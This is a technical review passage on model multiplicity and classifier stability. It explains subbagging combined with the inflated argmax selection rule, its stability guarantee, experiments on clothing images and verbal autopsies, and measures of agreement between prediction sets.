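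### Arbitrary decisions or useful warnings

Hsu and Calmon worry about the harm to individuals. A bank may refuse someone a loan that an equally good model would have approved, and the harm is greater if a few companies or a government make most such decisions. Lockfisch and colleagues cite the philosophical view that an isolated arbitrary decision is not wrong in itself unless the person has a right to a non-arbitrary one, and they argue that patients have such a right.

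When a case is nearly tied, models with almost identical scores can give it different labels, so Hsu and Calmon prefer to measure the spread of the scores. But a wide spread may not affect any decision. In Miller and Blume's data on heart attack patients, the neural network's estimates varied most for patients far above the high-risk threshold of about 7%.

Singh and Castillo would resolve the doubt in the prisoner's favour by using the lowest score that any of the 78 models gives. Compared with the models at the start of their search, this policy reduced the share of non-reoffenders labelled as risks from 43% to 28%, but raised the share of reoffenders who were missed from 17% to 31%. Accuracy rose from 65% to 71%, largely because most people in the test data did not reoffend and the policy predicts that outcome more often.

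*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) instead describes a procedure for making the models agree. It builds on Roth and colleagues' observation that if two models differ substantially over a group of cases, at least one of them must be wrong there, and labelled data can show which. The procedure repeatedly picks the two models that differ most and finds the validation cases on which one gives clearly higher probabilities than the other. It then moves the less accurate model's probabilities towards the true labels and the average prediction of all the models, if this reduces the error. With 25 models on each of four data sets, the procedure cut the disagreement rate by 91% to 99.8%, while accuracy changed by between −0.7% and +2.6% compared with averaging the models.

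Here, two models disagree when their probabilities differ by more than 0.05, so they can disagree and still predict the same label. Reconciliation also does little to correct mistakes that all the models share. The experiments measure agreement among the reconciled models, which does not show that a new sample of data would lead to the same consensus. Edelhertz and colleagues instead average over near-optimal models to stabilise the prediction.

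Disagreement between models is useful when a person can review doubtful cases. Prastalo and Jablonka found that one extra retraining was enough to rank predictions by how fragile they were, and the 30% ranked most fragile contained 48% to 83% of all label changes. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, used several models to decide which cases an expert should review. Far fewer wrong predictions went unreviewed than with a single model, though the number of reviews rose moderately. They warn that two small groups of models can still disagree, and that models can agree and all be wrong.

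The two views of multiplicity are compatible. Comparing several models' predictions shows which cases are doubtful, and someone who skips this comparison and deploys only one of the models makes an arbitrary choice without noticing.

Lockfisch and colleagues also tested ensembles of two, five and ten networks that give a label only if all members agree and otherwise leave the case to a doctor. Abstaining doesn't count as contradicting another answer, so two ensembles of ten contradict each other only if all the networks in one agree on a label and all the networks in the other agree on a different one. Even for an image that splits the 50 networks evenly between two labels, this would happen for fewer than three in a million randomly drawn pairs of ensembles.

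Abstaining leaves some cases without an answer. An ensemble of two abstains whenever its members disagree, which happens on about 10.6% of the ultrasounds with EfficientNetB2, and larger ensembles abstain more often. On the ultrasounds, two of the four designs had slightly lower measured stability with ensembles of ten than with single networks, but the measure doesn't count a case as stable if the other ensemble abstains. Abstention also doesn't catch mistakes that all the networks share, so the ensemble reports the wrong label for some of the chest X-rays with no sign of doubt.

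A label that stays the same across seeds may still change with a new training sample. When Prastalo and Jablonka averaged five networks trained on the same sample with different seeds, disagreement across samples changed by less than one percentage point on eight of the nine data sets. Averaging five networks trained on different bootstrap samples reduced that disagreement by 40% to 54% on all nine.

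## Bagging and the inflated argmax: a set-valued classifier with guaranteed stability

Averaging networks trained on different resamples made the chemistry predictions more consistent. Soloff and colleagues proved that this kind of averaging gives tail stability for any learning algorithm on any data. Stable scores can still be nearly tied, so they paired the averaging with the inflated argmax, a new selection rule that reports more than one label when the top scores are close. They proved a bound on the resulting classifier's selection stability, measured by the share of removals after which the new set shares no label with the old one.

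### Why averaging over resamples stabilises the scores

Bagging, short for "bootstrap aggregating", was proposed by Breiman in 1996 as a way to stabilise any learning algorithm. It draws $B$ random resamples of the training data, called bags, trains a model on each, and averages the models' scores for each input. Breiman's bags each contain $n$ draws with replacement. In subbagging, each bag contains $m$ different examples, often half of the training data. The algorithm that trains each model is called the base learner. If it outputs only a label, that output can be treated as a score of 1 for the label and 0 for all the others.

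The theory is simplest for an ideal version of subbagging that averages over every possible bag. Let $\rho = m/n$ be the share of the training data in each bag. For a given input, let $a_i^+$ be the average score vector over the bags that contain example $i$, and $a_i^-$ the average over the bags that don't. The overall average is

$$\bar p = \rho\, a_i^+ + (1-\rho)\, a_i^-.$$

If someone removes example $i$ and repeats the procedure, the possible bags are exactly the ones that never contained it. The new average is therefore $a_i^-$, and the scores move by

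$$\bar p - \bar p^{\setminus i} = \rho\,(a_i^+ - a_i^-).$$

With half-size bags, half of the models are trained without the removed example, but this alone does not make the scores stable. For example, a base learner might label a certain picture "shirt" with a score of 1 if training example 17 is in the bag, and "coat" with a score of 1 if it isn't. Removing example 17 then moves the averaged scores from $(0.5, 0.5)$ to $(0, 1)$, a distance of 0.71, while removing any other example has no effect on this picture's scores.

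The rest of the proof shows that something similar holds for every base learner: a few examples may matter a lot, but not many can. The scores for the picture vary from bag to bag. Their variance, meaning the average squared distance from $\bar p$, can't exceed $1 - 1/L$, because the scores are non-negative and sum to one. Whether example $i$ is in the bag accounts for a part of this variance equal to

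$$\rho(1-\rho)\,\|a_i^+ - a_i^-\|^2 = \frac{1-\rho}{\rho}\,\|\bar p - \bar p^{\setminus i}\|^2.$$

If the examples entered the bags independently of one another, these parts could not add up to more than the whole variance. With bags of a fixed size there is a slight dependence, since each example in a bag takes up a place, and the only effect on the result is to replace $n$ by $n-1$:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \|\bar p - \bar p^{\setminus i}\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{1 - 1/L}{n-1}\cdot\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}.$$

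For the learner that depends on example 17, with two labels and half-size bags, the left side is $0.5/n$ and the right side is $0.5/(n-1)$. So the bound on the average squared movement can hardly be improved.

Dividing the right side by $\varepsilon^2$ gives the largest possible share of removals that move the scores by $\varepsilon$ or more, which is tail stability. Soloff and colleagues studied this share for learners that output a single number between 0 and 1. They constructed a base learner for which the instability of subbagging is within roughly a factor of $\pi$ of the guarantee. They also showed that no comparable guarantee is possible for the single most influential example. For some base learners, removing that example moves a bagged output by the full $\rho$, however large the data set is.

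Experiments with other kinds of output suggest that the improvement can be large. Soloff and colleagues trained regression trees, which predict a number, on 500 simulated examples. Subbagging with 10,000 bags reduced the average squared change after removing an example from 0.0107 to 0.0000047. They also reanalysed a study of German reunification in which economists had imitated West Germany with a weighted mix of 16 other countries. Removing Denmark, which had a weight of zero, reduced the United States' weight from 22% to zero. Subbagging cut the average squared change in the weights from 0.0532 to 0.0125. The smaller improvement with only 16 examples is consistent with the factor of $n-1$ in the bound.

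### From the argmax to the inflated argmax

A selection rule is $\varepsilon$-compatible if the sets it returns for any two score vectors less than $\varepsilon$ apart share a label. Given tail stability, such a rule is enough to make the classifier stable. The challenge is to find one that rarely returns more than one label.

The inflated argmax starts from the score vectors for which one label is a clear winner. For label $j$, these form the region

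$$R_j^\varepsilon = \Big\{ v : v_j \ge \max_{\ell \ne j} v_\ell + \varepsilon/\sqrt 2 \Big\}.$$

The rule then reports every label whose region is less than $\varepsilon$ away from the actual scores $w$:

$$\operatorname{argmax}^{\varepsilon}(w) = \big\{ j : \operatorname{dist}(w, R_j^\varepsilon) < \varepsilon \big\}.$$

The inflated argmax reports a label if changing the scores by less than $\varepsilon$ could make that label win by at least $\varepsilon/\sqrt 2$. The label with the highest score is always reported, and it is reported alone exactly when it leads the second-highest label by at least $\varepsilon/\sqrt 2$.

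The margin of $\varepsilon/\sqrt 2$ keeps the regions of any two labels at least $\varepsilon$ apart, so moving the scores by less than $\varepsilon$ cannot turn one single label into another. To go from a lead of $\varepsilon/\sqrt 2$ for shirt to a lead of $\varepsilon/\sqrt 2$ for coat, the difference between the two scores has to change by $\sqrt 2\,\varepsilon$. The shortest movement that does this lowers one score and raises the other by $\varepsilon/\sqrt 2$ each, and it has length $\varepsilon$.

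Sets of different sizes must not contradict each other either, and the case of three labels shows how the rule prevents this. Three scores that sum to one correspond to a point in an equilateral triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one label. The ordinary argmax divides the triangle into three pieces that meet in the middle. The inflated argmax moves these pieces apart, leaving a strip of width $\varepsilon$ between each pair, and returns both labels inside a strip. Where the three strips meet, it returns all three labels. This central area is a Reuleaux triangle, which has curved sides and the same width, here $\varepsilon$, in every direction. It separates, for example, the piece for label 2 from the strip for labels 1 and 3. Soloff and colleagues proved that the rule is $\varepsilon$-compatible for any number of labels.

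Nobody has to measure distances to regions in order to use the rule, because it amounts to a cutoff that depends on the scores. Sort the scores so that $w_{(1)} \ge w_{(2)} \ge \cdots$ and find

$$\hat k = \max\Big\{k : \Big(\sum_{\ell=1}^{k} (w_{(\ell)} - w_{(k)})\Big)^2 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{k} (w_{(\ell)} - w_{(k)})^2 \le \varepsilon^2 \Big\}.$$

Let $A_1$ be the average of the top $\hat k$ scores and $A_2$ the average of their squares. The rule reports every label whose score is above

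$$t = \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt 2} + A_1 - \sqrt{\hat k + 1}\,\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon^2}{\hat k} + A_1^2 - A_2}.$$

Take the picture with scores of 0.41 for shirt, 0.39 for T-shirt/top and 0.20 for pullover, and let $\varepsilon = 0.05$, so that $\varepsilon^2 = 0.0025$.

1. For $k = 2$ the sum is $0.02^2 + 0.02^2 = 0.0008$, which is below 0.0025. For $k = 3$ it is far above, since the pullover score is so much lower. So $\hat k = 2$.
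2. The top two scores have an average of $A_1 = 0.40$, and their squares have an average of $A_2 = 0.1601$.
3. The cutoff is $t = 0.0354 + 0.40 - \sqrt 3 \times \sqrt{0.00125 - 0.0001} \approx 0.377$.

The rule therefore returns {shirt, T-shirt/top}. After the removal that changed the scores to $(0.395, 0.405, 0.20)$, the cutoff is about 0.375 and the rule returns the same set, while the argmax changes from "shirt" to "T-shirt/top".

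The doubtful garment from the beginning, with scores of 0.46 for shirt and 0.41 for T-shirt/top, gets the single label "shirt" at this $\varepsilon$ because shirt's lead of 0.05 is larger than $0.05/\sqrt 2 \approx 0.035$. A single label from the inflated argmax means that a small change in the scores would not produce a contradictory answer. The label may still be more likely wrong than right, as it is here according to the model's scores.

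### The guarantee

An $\varepsilon$-compatible rule turns tail stability into selection stability with the same $\delta$. For any base learner, the subbagged scores followed by the inflated argmax therefore have selection stability

$$\delta = \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\cdot\frac{1 - 1/L}{n-1}\cdot\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}.$$

For bags drawn with replacement, $\rho$ is the probability that a given example appears in a bag at least once, $1 - (1 - 1/n)^m$.

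For the clothing pictures, with $n = 60{,}000$, ten labels, half-size bags and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the formula gives

$$\delta = 400 \times \frac{0.9}{59{,}999} \times 1 \approx 0.006.$$

So for any picture, at most 360 of the 60,000 possible removals can lead to a contradictory set. With 1,000 training examples, the bound is $400 \times 0.9/999 \approx 0.36$, so more than a third of the removals could do so. Raising $\varepsilon$ lowers this bound but makes the sets less informative. Getting to $\delta = 0.01$ with 1,000 examples takes $\varepsilon = 0.30$, and then the rule returns a single label only if it leads by 0.21. With 60,000 examples, $\varepsilon = 0.039$ and a lead of 0.027 are enough.

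The number of labels has little effect on the bound, since the factor $1 - 1/L$ only rises from a half for two labels towards one as $L$ grows, which at most doubles the bound. The size of the bags matters more. With 1,000 examples, reducing the bags from half the data to a tenth lowers $\rho/(1-\rho)$ from 1 to $1/9$ and the bound from 0.36 to 0.04, but each model is then trained on only 100 examples and will usually be less accurate. Breiman's bags, with $n$ draws with replacement, contain about 63% of the examples and give a bound 1.7 times as high as half-size bags do. If every bag contains every example exactly once, bagging does not improve stability, because all the models are trained on the same data.

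### How small the sets can be

The fixed-margin rule is simpler and also $\varepsilon$-compatible. It reports every label whose score is less than $\varepsilon/\sqrt 2$ below the highest score (about 0.035 when $\varepsilon = 0.05$). Soloff and colleagues proved that the inflated argmax never reports a label that the fixed-margin rule leaves out. The two rules are identical when there are two labels.

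The fixed-margin rule and the inflated argmax can differ as soon as there are three labels. Suppose the scores are 0.345 for shirt, 0.345 for T-shirt/top and 0.31 for pullover. The fixed-margin rule includes all three, since 0.31 is exactly 0.035 below the top score and the margin is slightly wider. The inflated argmax has a cutoff of 0.319 and leaves out the pullover. For "pullover" to become the clear winner, two other scores have to fall behind it, and the shortest movement that achieves this is 0.057 long. If only one other label were ahead by the same amount, a movement of just under 0.050 would be enough. The fixed-margin rule compares each score only with the top score, so it treats the two situations alike.

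When many labels score near the top, the inflated argmax can return much smaller sets than the fixed-margin rule. Soloff and colleagues drew 1,000 random score vectors for each of several numbers of labels and applied both rules with $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The inflated argmax's sets were on average 78% as large as the fixed-margin rule's for 25 labels, and 48% as large for 100 labels. But these scores were very flat. The highest of 100 such scores is typically around 0.07, about the same as the margin, so the fixed-margin rule often includes most of the labels. A classifier that usually has two or three serious candidates would gain much less.

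The optimality result compares the inflated argmax with every $\varepsilon$-compatible rule that always includes the highest-scoring label and treats all labels alike, so that swapping two labels' scores just swaps the labels in the set. Whenever such a rule returns a single label, the inflated argmax does too. To see why, suppose the rule returns only "shirt" for some scores. If the scores of shirt and coat are swapped, it must return only "coat". These two sets have no label in common, so the two score vectors must be at least $\varepsilon$ apart. The distance between the vectors is $\sqrt 2$ times the gap between the two scores, so the gap must be at least $\varepsilon/\sqrt 2$. The same argument works for every other label, so shirt leads all of them by at least $\varepsilon/\sqrt 2$, which is exactly when the inflated argmax returns "shirt" alone.

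The inflated argmax and the fixed-margin rule return a single label under exactly the same condition, so this result does not distinguish them. The advantage of the inflated argmax is that when both rules return more than one label, its set is sometimes smaller. The result concerns only how often a set has one label, so it does not show that the inflated argmax gives the smallest sets on average.

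### The experiment on clothing pictures

Soloff and colleagues tested the method on Fashion-MNIST, using the small neural network described earlier as the base learner. They compared four classifiers, pairing either the network alone or a subbagged version with either the argmax or the inflated argmax at $\varepsilon = 0.05$. The subbagged version averaged 1,000 networks, each trained on 30,000 of the 60,000 pictures.

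To measure stability, they sampled 500 training pictures and removed them one at a time. For each of the 10,000 test pictures, they counted the share of the 500 removals that led to a contradictory set. The worst-case instability is the highest share for any test picture. They also recorded each classifier's average set size and how often it reported the true label alone.

| Scores from | Selection rule | True label alone | Average number of labels | Worst-case instability |
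|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | Argmax | 87.9% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| One network | Inflated argmax | 87.3% | 1.015 | 1.000 |
| 1,000 networks | Argmax | 89.3% | 1.000 | 0.966 |
| 1,000 networks | Inflated argmax | 88.6% | 1.018 | 0.000 |

With both steps together, removing a training picture never produced a contradictory set for any test picture. The inflated argmax alone made little difference to the single network, because a removal often changed the network's scores by much more than 0.05. Subbagging alone made unstable predictions much rarer, but at least one test picture still changed its label after 483 of the 500 removals.

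The inflated argmax made the predictions only slightly less informative. The sets averaged 1.018 labels, so at most 1.8% of the pictures got more than one label. Subbagging raised the share of pictures given only the true label by 1.4 percentage points, and the inflated argmax lowered it by 0.7, so the full method did slightly better than the original network on this measure. The gain comes from the averaging, so someone who cared only about accuracy would use the averaged scores with the ordinary argmax.

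The sets are too small to add much coverage. The credit that Soloff and colleagues gave for sets containing the true label implies that about 1.4% of the pictures got a set of several labels that included the right one. Another 88.6% got the true label alone, so coverage is about 90%, less than a percentage point above that of the subbagged argmax. The pictures that got several labels were mostly hard cases, though. When their sets contained the true label, it had the highest score only 47% of the time.

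Soloff and colleagues also applied other selection rules to the same subbagged scores. Three of these rules choose the set with the highest expected score, where a set scores well if it is small and contains the correct label. The three rules differ in how much credit they give to larger sets.

| Selection rule, with 1,000 networks | True label alone | Average number of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Inflated argmax, $\varepsilon = 0.05$ | 88.6% | 1.02 |
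| Best set, little credit for larger sets | 83.3% | 1.12 |
| Best set by the F1 score | 82.5% | 1.14 |
| Best set, more credit for larger sets | 74.4% | 1.25 |
| Cumulative cutoff at 0.8 | 70.4% | 1.36 |
| Top-2 | 0% | 2.00 |

The inflated argmax has the smallest sets, partly because it adds labels only for near-ties. It covers about 90% of the pictures, while the cumulative cutoff, by the same kind of inference, covers at least 95%. If a user gives generous credit for sets of two, every other rule in the table except top-2 scores higher than the inflated argmax, with 0.907 to 0.915 against 0.897.

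The comparison also omits stability, the property the method is designed for, because Soloff and colleagues did not measure it for the other rules. At least one of them, the cumulative cutoff at 0.8, is very stable. If two of its sets have no label in common, the first set's labels have a total score of at least 0.8 in one score vector and at most 0.2 in the other, and the reverse holds for the second set. With ten labels, two such score vectors must be at least 0.38 apart. The cutoff rule is thus $\varepsilon$-compatible for every $\varepsilon$ up to 0.38, and with subbagged scores it has a much stronger stability guarantee than the inflated argmax at 0.05. Top-2 has no such property, because a small change in the scores of four nearly tied labels can change the set from {shirt, coat} to {dress, pullover}. The inflated argmax is therefore not the only rule with a guarantee, but it lets the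 user choose $\varepsilon$ without giving up informativeness for more stability than that.

### What the guarantee is worth with 1,000 bags

Soloff and colleagues quote the bound of 0.006 for this experiment. But the bound assumes an average over all possible bags, and there are far too many to train on. With $B$ random bags, the averaged scores contain some noise from the choice of bags, and a second run of the same procedure would give slightly different scores even with no picture removed. Soloff and colleagues account for this in a second version of the theorem:

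$$\delta = \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\Big(1 - \frac1L\Big)\Big(\frac{1}{n-1}\cdot\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} + \frac{16e^2}{B}\Big).$$

They do not work out this bound for their experiment, but it takes only a moment. With $B = 1{,}000$, the term for the removed picture is $1/59{,}999 \approx 0.000017$ and the term for the random bags is $118.2/1{,}000 \approx 0.118$. The result is

$$\delta = 400 \times 0.9 \times (0.000017 + 0.118) \approx 42.6.$$

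A share can never exceed 1, so this bound guarantees nothing for the classifier actually trained. Reducing the bound to 0.012, twice the ideal value, would take about 7 million bags.

Part of the problem is that the constant $16e^2 \approx 118$ is larger than necessary. A single score vector has variance at most $1 - 1/L$, and averaging $B$ independent ones divides the variance by $B$. The noise enters twice, once with the removed picture and once without it, and allowing for the worst combination of the two gives a factor of only 4. The bound is then about 1.45, still above 1, and reducing it to twice its ideal value takes 240,000 bags, or four per training picture. For a single numerical output, Soloff and colleagues similarly note that the guarantee requires about as many bags as there are examples, which they call "typically unrealistic in practice".

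A larger $\varepsilon$ gives a meaningful guarantee with 1,000 bags. With the factor of 4, the bound is 0.05 at $\varepsilon = 0.27$. The inflated argmax would then report a single label only if that label led by at least 0.19, so more pictures would get two or more labels. At $\varepsilon = 0.38$ the bound is about 0.025, and the same bound applies to the cumulative cutoff at 0.8.

The measured instability was nevertheless zero, which shows how loose the bound is for these networks. It allows for complete disagreement among the 1,000 networks about a picture, but they agree about most pictures. Even strong disagreement would cause little instability. Suppose that, over all possible bags, half of the networks give a picture a score of 1 for "shirt" and the other half a score of 1 for "coat". In a random selection of 1,000 bags, the share for shirt has a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage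 points. Two independent selections give contradictory results only if one puts shirt at 51.8% or more and the other at 48.2% or less, which has a probability of under 4%.

However, the measurement is not a proof. For any one picture, if none of 500 random removals produces a contradiction, the true share of removals that do could still be as high as about 0.6%. The measurement also covers only one data set and one kind of network.

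In an independent test, Edelhertz and colleagues applied the same combination, with 500 half-size bags, to nine classifiers on the verbal autopsies. The average instability rounded to 0.000 for all nine, and the average set size was between 1.02 and 1.16 labels. The worst-case instability was zero for two classifiers, but it was 0.19 for a decision tree, 0.18 for naive Bayes and 0.29 for logistic regression. With 6,115 training examples, five causes of death and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the ideal bound is 0.052.

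These three results don't contradict the theorem, because Edelhertz and colleagues used a finite number of bags and measured instability more strictly, with a partial penalty for some overlapping sets. But the results show that one can't assume the ideal bound holds for a classifier with a few hundred bags. Noise from the bags can even make a stable classifier less stable if one keeps the ordinary argmax.

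### Computing cost and extensions

Soloff and colleagues name the computation required for bagging as the main limitation of their method. Training all the models for the clothing experiment took only four hours on ten processors because the network is tiny. If training time is proportional to the amount of data, training 1,000 models, each on half of the data, takes about 500 times as much computation as training one model on all of it. Every new input must then go through all 1,000 models. Bagging is routine for decision trees, since a random forest already works this way, but hardly possible for a network that takes weeks to train. Training the models in parallel saves time, and using smaller bags reduces the computation and strengthens the guarantee.

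Larger bags may also give stable results. Edelhertz and colleagues found that the instability of a neural network was about as low with bags containing 95% of the data as with bags containing 50%, even though the theoretical bound is 19 times as high for the larger bags. Someone who needs the accuracy of training on nearly all the data therefore need not give up stability. Edelhertz and colleagues recommend choosing both the bag size and $\varepsilon$ by trial and error, because neither can be set directly to produce a particular set size.

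Some scores need no bagging. If each person votes for one item and the scores are vote shares, removing one of $n$ voters changes the scores by at most about $\sqrt 2/n$. Liang, Soloff and colleagues (2025) give this example in *Assumption-free stability for ranking problems*, which extends the method to rankings. To choose the best $k$ items from a list, their inflated top-$k$ keeps the $k-1$ items with the highest scores and applies the inflated argmax to the rest, so the shortlist exceeds $k$ items only if there is a near-tie for the last place. With scores of 0.30, 0.25, 0.16, 0.15 and 0.14 and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, a shortlist of three becomes a shortlist of all five. If the underlying scores have tail stability, the lists before and after a removal have at least $k$ items in common for all but a fraction $\delta$ of the removals. For complete rankings, Liang and colleagues similarly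 report a set of possible orders.

The method also applies to choosing between statistical models, such as those that use different sets of variables. *Stabilizing black-box model selection with the inflated argmax* (2024) treats each candidate model as a label. The method repeats the selection on many bags and applies the inflated argmax to the averaged results, which gives a single model if there is a clear winner and a short list otherwise.

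## Measuring agreement between prediction sets, and when averaging models makes it worse

The guarantee for bagging with the inflated argmax limits how often retraining gives a set that shares no label with the original. By that standard, {coat} agrees perfectly with a set of all ten clothing labels. In their study of verbal autopsies, Edelhertz and colleagues compared this standard with two stricter ones. They also found that averaging models can make an already stable classifier less stable.

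### Scoring a pair of sets

Suppose a classifier reports the set $A$ for an input, and the set $B$ after someone changes the training data and retrains it. Three measures of their disagreement run from 0 to 1:

$$d_{\text{disjoint}} = \mathbf{1}\{A \cap B = \varnothing\}, \qquad d_{\text{overlap}} = 1 - \frac{|A \cap B|}{\min(|A|, |B|)}, \qquad d_{\text{Jaccard}} = 1 - \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

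The overlap measure depends on how much of the smaller set lies inside the larger one. The Jaccard measure compares the number of shared labels with the number that appear in either set. Averaging any of these scores over many retrained models gives the instability for one input.

| Pair of sets | Disjointness | Overlap | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|
| {coat} and {coat, shirt} | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| {coat, shirt} and {shirt, dress} | 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
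| {coat} and {dress} | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| {coat} and all ten labels | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |

For two sets with one label each, the three measures always give the same score. Disjointness and overlap differ only if the sets share a label but each also has a label that the other lacks. This is rare when most sets have one label, and Edelhertz and colleagues found that the two measures seldom gave different results.

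All three measures favour large sets, but to very different degrees. Suppose two classifiers each pick $k$ of the ten clothing labels at random. Their expected disagreement is:

| Labels in each set | Disjointness | Overlap | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.004 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neither classifier has looked at the picture, yet with five labels each they almost never contradict each other.

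Statisticians have the same difficulty when they measure how consistently a method selects variables. *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features* (2020) defines a measure as corrected for chance if the expected score of a random selection does not depend on how many items it contains. *An information theoretic approach to quantify the stability of feature selection* (2024) lists the Jaccard measure among those without this correction. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, checked 15 existing measures against five requirements and found none that met them all. One requirement is that only identical sets get a perfect score, which the Jaccard measure satisfies but disjointness and overlap do not.

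The arguments for disjointness are that it fits the interpretation of a set as a claim about where the true label lies, and that it comes with a theorem. Edelhertz and colleagues object that it always favours methods that report several labels, because any shared label counts as full agreement. They recommend overlap in most cases. If the labels keep their order and one more enters the set, they would call the prediction stable and record the change in set size, which they measure separately.

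Overlap does not penalize a change from {coat} to all ten labels. The average set size may also miss such a change, because it can stay the same while some sets grow and others shrink. The Jaccard measure detects it, but also counts adding a second label to {coat} as half as much disagreement as replacing coat with a different label. Whether that is too harsh depends on the use. If a hospital treats a patient after a single diagnosis and orders another test after two, a second label changes what happens to the patient. *Replicable Conformal Prediction* (2026) goes further and requires identical sets.

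### Nine classifiers for causes of death

The verbal autopsies come from India, Mexico, the Philippines and Tanzania, and health professionals determined the true cause of each death. Edelhertz and colleagues grouped the causes into cancers, cardiovascular disease, external injuries, infectious diseases and everything else. The 1,726 test deaths all came from Dar es Salaam, and the 6,115 training deaths came from elsewhere.

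They removed 500 training examples, one at a time. To avoid training 500 new half-size bags for every removal, they drew a large pool of bags in advance and, for each removal, used only the bags that didn't contain the removed example. The table shows instability on the overlap measure. The inflated argmax uses $\varepsilon = 0.05$, except for InSilicoVA, a model designed for verbal autopsies, where it uses 0.1. "Worst" is the value for the least stable of the 1,726 test deaths.

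| Classifier | Mean, original | Mean, subbagged | Worst, original | Worst, inflated argmax only | Worst, subbagged only | Worst, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.155 | 0.011 | 0.986 | 0.952 | 0.908 | 0.022 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.159 | 0.003 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.826 | 0.000 |
| InSilicoVA | 0.002 | 0.013 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 1.000 | 0.045 |
| Decision tree | 0.002 | 0.013 | 0.158 | 0.158 | 0.914 | 0.190 |
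| Restricted decision tree | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.794 | 0.000 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.000 | 0.012 | 0.082 | 0.024 | 0.980 | 0.182 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.000 | 0.019 | 0.284 | 0.223 | 0.976 | 0.028 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.280 | 0.004 | 0.958 | 0.005 |
| Logistic regression | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.210 | 0.004 | 0.720 | 0.285 |

Subbagging made the two unstable classifiers much more stable. Removing one example changed the neural network's answer for an average of about 270 deaths without subbagging and about 19 with it. The other seven classifiers were already stable, and subbagging made all of them less stable. The average number of changed answers stayed small for these seven, but the worst cases became much worse.

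When the inflated argmax was added, the average was almost zero for all nine classifiers, and Edelhertz and colleagues conclude that this combination is the most consistent option. However, for four of the seven stable classifiers (the ordinary decision tree, naive Bayes, linear discriminant analysis and logistic regression), the worst case was lower with the inflated argmax alone. Using it alone also requires training only one model instead of 500, but no theorem then guarantees the result for an arbitrary classifier.

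Changes in accuracy don't reliably predict changes in stability. Subbagging raised the accuracy of the restricted decision tree from 41.4% to 49.9%, but also raised its worst-case instability from 0.004 to 0.794. High stability didn't mean high coverage either. With both steps, the sets contained the true cause for only 42% to 66% of the deaths, depending on the classifier.

### Larger changes to the training data

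To test larger changes, Edelhertz and colleagues removed groups of examples or drew whole bootstrap samples, 200 times each. They had to train a new ensemble every time, because almost every bag contains at least one example from a large removed group.

The result for the ordinary decision tree reversed. Subbagging raised the tree's mean instability from 0.002 to 0.013 under single removals but lowered it from 0.317 to 0.125 under bootstrap resampling. It added about 19 changed answers per removal and prevented about 330 per resample, which is a worthwhile exchange for someone who expects to retrain on substantially different data. Subbagging made almost no difference to linear discriminant analysis and naive Bayes under the larger changes. Both decision trees benefited, but Edelhertz and colleagues could not tell whether the reversal is specific to trees.

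### Less improvement on the Jaccard measure

The inflated argmax looks much less impressive on the Jaccard measure. Edelhertz and colleagues give all three measures for the neural network:

| Method | Mean, disjointness | Mean, overlap | Mean, Jaccard | Worst, disjointness | Worst, overlap | Worst, Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subbagging with argmax | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.908 | 0.908 | 0.908 |
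| Subbagging with inflated argmax | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.012 | 0.002 | 0.022 | 0.493 |

The behavior of the two methods near ties may explain why the Jaccard average barely moved. With two leading labels, the argmax switches at one point, the exact tie, where the answer goes from {cancer} to {infection} and the Jaccard score is 1. The inflated argmax switches at two points, one on each side of the tie, where a single label becomes a pair or a pair becomes a single label, and the score at each is 0.5. If inputs are about equally common near all of these points, the inflated argmax changes twice as often, but each change scores half as much. The average then stays the same while the worst case falls to about a half, which is close to the results in the table.

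No selection rule that uses the scores can avoid these jumps entirely, because its output must change somewhere. Even the smallest change, adding one label to a set of $k$, lowers the Jaccard index by $1/(k+1)$. Soloff and colleagues mention this index as a stricter measure for future work.

### Equalizing the influence of training examples

To explain why subbagging makes some classifiers more stable and others less stable, Edelhertz and colleagues start from an explanation in Grandvalet's *Bagging Equalizes Influence* (2004). The influence of a training example is how much the predictions depend on it. In linear regression, for instance, one can measure it by how far the fitted value at a point moves when the observed value there changes by one unit. Grandvalet considers a method unstable if some examples are highly influential. Each example is absent from about 37% of bootstrap samples,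 and the models trained on those samples can't depend on it.

Grandvalet tested whether bagging's effect comes from the examples missing from each bootstrap sample. He fitted smooth curves to bootstrap samples of a small data set. When he counted repeated examples only once, the averaged curve was nearly identical to the ordinary bagged one. When he gave the missing examples a small weight instead of none, the averaged curve moved back towards the unbagged fit.

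Bagging makes the influence of data points more equal, which can make predictions better or worse. The median of 20 numbers depends directly on the middle two, and bagging spreads some of their weight to their neighbours. When Grandvalet drew all the numbers from one normal distribution, bagging reduced the variance of the median from 0.069 to 0.061. But when 70% of them came from a distribution ten times as wide, bagging raised the variance from 1.121 to 1.544, because the neighbours were often outliers to which the plain median gives no weight.

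Bagging is also less effective against groups of similar examples, since a bag escapes the group's influence only if it contains none of them. In Grandvalet's curves, an isolated outlier kept about 63% of its influence, while two outliers side by side kept about 86% of their joint influence. If each bag holds half the data, only about one bag in a thousand would contain none of ten given examples. Edelhertz and colleagues suggest that this is why subbagging sometimes does nothing against large changes to the data. This doesn't explain why the decision trees improved. Bühlmann and Yu argued in 2002 that bagging smooths hard thresholds, which may be part of the reason, since trees consist of such thresholds.

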